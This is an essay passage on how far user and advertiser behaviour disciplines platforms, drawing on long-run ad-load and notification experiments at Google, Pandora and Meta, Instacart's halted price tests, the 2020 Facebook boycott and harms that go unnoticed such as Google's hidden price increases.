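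1. Keep the same people in each group for months, so that habits have time to form. (Google tracked cookies, which identify a browser and not a person.)
2. Then show both groups the same page. Any remaining difference in how often they click comes from what they saw before.
3. To follow the learning as it happens, show the three-ad page each day to a new random sample of people who normally see two ads. They see the same page as the long-term group that day, but they have not had time to get used to it.

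If the new sample clicks on ads in 10 of every 100 searches and the long-term group clicks in 8, months of seeing three ads have made the long-term group a fifth less willing to click. Google tracked ten changes to its ads in this way. People's willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, and it rose or fell depending on the quality of the ads they had seen.

A simple example shows how this can mislead a company. A website earns $100,000 a month from search ads. An extra ad raises this by 10% at first, but people's willingness to click eventually falls by 20%, with a quarter of the remaining fall occurring each month. Revenue in month m is then

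$110,000 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75^(m−1))

| | Revenue with the extra ad | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | $110,000 | +$10,000 |
| Month 3 | $100,400 | +$400 |
| Month 6 | $93,200 | −$6,800 |
| Month 12 | $88,900 | −$11,100 |
| Whole year | $1,141,000 | −$59,000 |

A two-week test would show a gain of nearly 10%. After six months, the website would still have earned about $300 more in total than without the extra ad, but it would then fall behind. But if people's willingness to click fell by less than 9.1%, the extra ad would remain profitable indefinitely, however irritating they found it.

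In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It later found strong learning effects on smartphones and cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked for Google's search ads group, reported that the mobile cut was good for both users and the business. They had some reason to present the group's decisions favourably, but Google is unlikely to have halved the ads on a major product just for good publicity.

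### Later evidence on how many ads people will tolerate

The Google result is more than a decade old, and later experiments suggest that companies can often show a lot of ads without hurting long-run profit. The best evidence on how long people take to react to ads comes from the music service Pandora. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups that heard different numbers of ads for 21 months. People who heard more ads listened less, and the effect was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found.

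More ads also led more people to pay for Pandora's ad-free version, so annoying listeners earned the company some money. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, which covers another Pandora experiment with over seven million users, found that the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year to settle. A company that checked its results after six months would therefore count nearly all the new subscribers but only part of the lost listening.

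Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, tested search ads in an Android app store with over five million users. Moving from one ad to six raised revenue per user by 43% over 66 days, but reduced app installs by up to 5% and daily engagement by up to 2.2%. Six ads would earn less than one only if revenue per user fell by a further 30%. The loss of engagement would be far too small to cause that, even if it tripled over time as the effect did at Pandora.

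Profit gave the store a reason to remove some ads, because extra ads brought in no extra money in searches where people rarely installed the advertised apps. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan built an algorithm that used recent results to choose the number of ads for each search. It earned about as much as always showing five ads and led to around 3% more installs. But it showed an average of 3.1 ads per search, while the store had previously shown only one.

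Facebook's users seem to react even less to the number of ads. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 people a browser extension, which hid 82% of the ads for one group. That group spent only 6% more time on Facebook, and the effect stayed small over 19 weeks. Few people in the experiment switched between Facebook and its competitors. The relevance of the ads mattered more than their number. When the extension replaced people's ads with ones meant for other users, they eventually spent 13% less time on the site. This fits Google's finding about quality, and it gives Facebook a much stronger incentive to show relevant ads than to show fewer.

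### Fewer notifications, more visits

A notification can bring someone back to an app within seconds, so a company that judges its notifications by this week's visits will tend to send too many. In an experiment that lasted more than a year, Facebook sent some users only the notifications it considered relevant. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that these users at first spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but after a year they were spending more. This is probably because people who receive a lot of pointless notifications start to ignore them or turn them off, and then miss the useful ones too.

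Instagram found a way to send substantially fewer notifications without losing engagement, even temporarily. Its earlier software favoured the notifications that people were most likely to click, but someone who opens Instagram ten times a day may click on a notification without making an extra visit. Meta (2022) described the replacement, which estimates how much each notification changes a person's behaviour.

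Meta had a financial reason to make both changes, since they raised use or left it the same. It had no such reason to turn on Quiet Mode by default for teenagers, which it did only in 2024.

Sigerson and colleagues asked 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, how often a long experiment reverses the result of a short one. The experts largely agreed that this is rare. They also thought that published examples exaggerate the problem because reversals are more interesting to write about. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months. Microsoft could not find any test in which a statistically significant result had changed direction.

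Even if mistakes are rare, large platforms can make many of them because they run at least 10,000 tests a year. At Netflix's rate of disagreement, running each test for two months instead of two weeks would change at least 500 of the resulting decisions. The experts also said that reversals are more common for some kinds of change, including changes to the quality of content. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, give two examples from feeds. Facebook removed some of its protections against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks but more after three months.

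These results qualify the evidence that hostile posts are profitable. The experiment that hid toxic posts on Facebook lasted six weeks, and YouTube's loss took more than three weeks to turn into a gain. Hiding toxic posts might therefore cost a platform less in the long run than the six-week figures suggest, though nobody has shown that toxic posts drive people away as clickbait seems to.

### Instacart's price tests

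Instacart delivers groceries from other companies' shops. It bought Eversight, a maker of pricing software, in 2022 and began offering retailers tests of individual prices the following year. Quartz reported that Instacart limited the tests to ten retail partners. Customers who ordered the same product from the same shop at the same time could see different prices. The tests were meant to help retailers learn what people would pay, according to the Associated Press's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

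On 9 December 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups published a study of Instacart's price tests. They had recruited 437 shoppers in four cities to fill online baskets with the same groceries at the same time. Nearly three-quarters of the products had more than one price, according to Shopifreaks' *Instacart ends its controversial dynamic price testing program* (2025). Reuters' *Instacart Ends AI-Based Variable Pricing After Consumer Ire* (2025) reported that some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others did.

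Groundwork Collaborative, one of the advocacy groups, estimated that the tests could cost a family up to $1,200 a year (*Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025)). Few families probably lost that much. Instacart said the tests were random and did not use data about individual shoppers. If so, some people paid less because of them, and a family shown a higher price for one item might have been shown a lower price for another. Retailers could do more lasting harm by using what they learned to raise prices for everyone.

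Instacart ended the tests on 22 December, 13 days after the study appeared and about two years after the tests became available. Good Morning America quoted Instacart's statement that the tests were "not okay" for a company built on trust.

Most of the conditions for market discipline were already met. The people harmed were paying customers who could leave Instacart for another delivery service or walk to the shop. But they could not see the harm, because a shopper looking at one screen cannot tell what other people are paying. The study made the harm visible, and two friends could easily check for it by opening the app and comparing prices.

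Instacart also faced pressure from regulators. In the week before its decision, Reuters reported that the FTC had questioned the company about Eversight. Instacart had also just agreed to pay $60 million to settle separate FTC allegations about its fees and marketing. Outsiders can't tell whether it was more afraid of losing customers or of another penalty. The decision probably cost Instacart little, because only ten retailers had access to the tests and the rest of its business could continue unchanged.

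The remedy was also narrow. Retailers may still charge different prices in different shops, according to PYMNTS's *Instacart Halts Algorithmic Price Testing Following Consumer Reports Study*. Two people ordering from the same shop now see the same price, but someone in another neighbourhood may pay more.

### When advertisers leave

Advertisers provide nearly all of a social network's revenue, so they can be expected to have more power over it than its users do. In 2020, civil rights groups tried to use that power by asking companies to stop advertising on Facebook in July, in protest at its handling of hate speech and misinformation. More than 1,000 advertisers publicly joined the campaign, called Stop Hate for Profit.

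Facebook had over 9 million advertisers, so the boycotters made up about 0.01% of them. Many were large, but Axios' *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue* (2020) reported that the 100 biggest advertisers provided only about 16% of Facebook's revenue, and that most of the rest came from small businesses with few other places to advertise. If all 100 had stopped advertising for the whole of July and nobody else had bought their ad slots, Facebook would have lost roughly 5% of its revenue for the quarter.

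Most of Facebook's largest advertisers did not stop advertising there during the July 2020 boycott. In *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?*, Hsu and Lutz (2020) reported estimates from the analytics company Pathmatics that the top 100 advertisers spent $221.4 million from 1 to 29 July, 12% less than the top 100 a year earlier. Nine of the 100 had formally announced a cut, and their spending fell from $26.2 million to about $0.5 million. That reduction was less than 0.4% of Facebook's average monthly advertising revenue that quarter. Pathmatics probably missed a lot of spending, since the top 100 advertisers accounted for 16% of Facebook's revenue, or over $1 billion a month, but even several times the estimated loss would have been small.

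Facebook's revenue for the quarter that included July rose 22% to $21.5 billion. Fortune (2020) reported that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff that the advertisers would be back "soon enough". The boycott may have cost Facebook more than this growth suggests, because the pandemic was also moving shops online and increasing demand for ads, as Adweek pointed out. But the loss was limited because the next bidder took each slot that a boycotter gave up, as happens when Meta removes a scam ad. The campaign also asked companies to leave for just one month, so Facebook knew when most of the money would return.

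X, then called Twitter, lost much more after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and loosened its rules on what people could post. It depended more on large brands than Facebook did, and many of them left. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. According to the figures used in the study of toxic posts, the average ad price also fell by more than half. By 2024 it was 27% higher than before the fall, though X may have been selling fewer ads.

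Losing advertisers who made up a large part of X's business did not make Musk restore the old rules. In August 2024 X sued an advertisers' association and several companies, accusing them of an illegal boycott. Market discipline works on owners who want to make money, but Musk was rich enough to put other aims first and was willing to bear the loss. The Facebook boycott failed for a different reason, because the advertisers who left were too small a part of its business.

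### Harms that cost the company nothing

Google cut its mobile ads because it earned less once people stopped clicking on them. It acted differently when advertisers did not notice that they were paying more. In the antitrust case *United States v. Google*, a federal court found that Google had raised the prices of its text ads with what it called "pricing knobs". PPC Land quoted the court's finding that Google did so in small steps, so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations in the auction. If advertisers had known, they could have bid less or complained.

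The court also cited an internal study that found Google could make its search results worse without losing revenue, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*. There is evidence that bad ads, by contrast, did cost Google money. Users could punish Google more easily for bad ads because ignoring an ad takes no effort, whereas a person who is unhappy with the search results has to find a better search engine.

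A longer experiment can show that a practice is driving users away, but it can't detect a harm that doesn't change their behavior. Facebook has kept a randomly chosen group of users almost free of ads since 2013. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, some of whom worked for Meta, asked 53,166 people with and without ads whether they would give up Facebook for a month in exchange for money. People with ads spent 9.4% less time on the site, but the median payment they wanted was $31.04, compared with $31.95 for people without ads, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

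This is good evidence that ordinary ads do not make Facebook much less valuable to a typical user, but we can learn little from it about scam ads. If one user in a hundred lost their savings to a fraudster they met through an ad, the median would hardly change, because the other 99 would value Facebook as before. Even if Facebook ran the experiment for another nine years, it would also miss losses to people who never use Facebook, such as an elderly man whose wife sent their savings to a fraudster.
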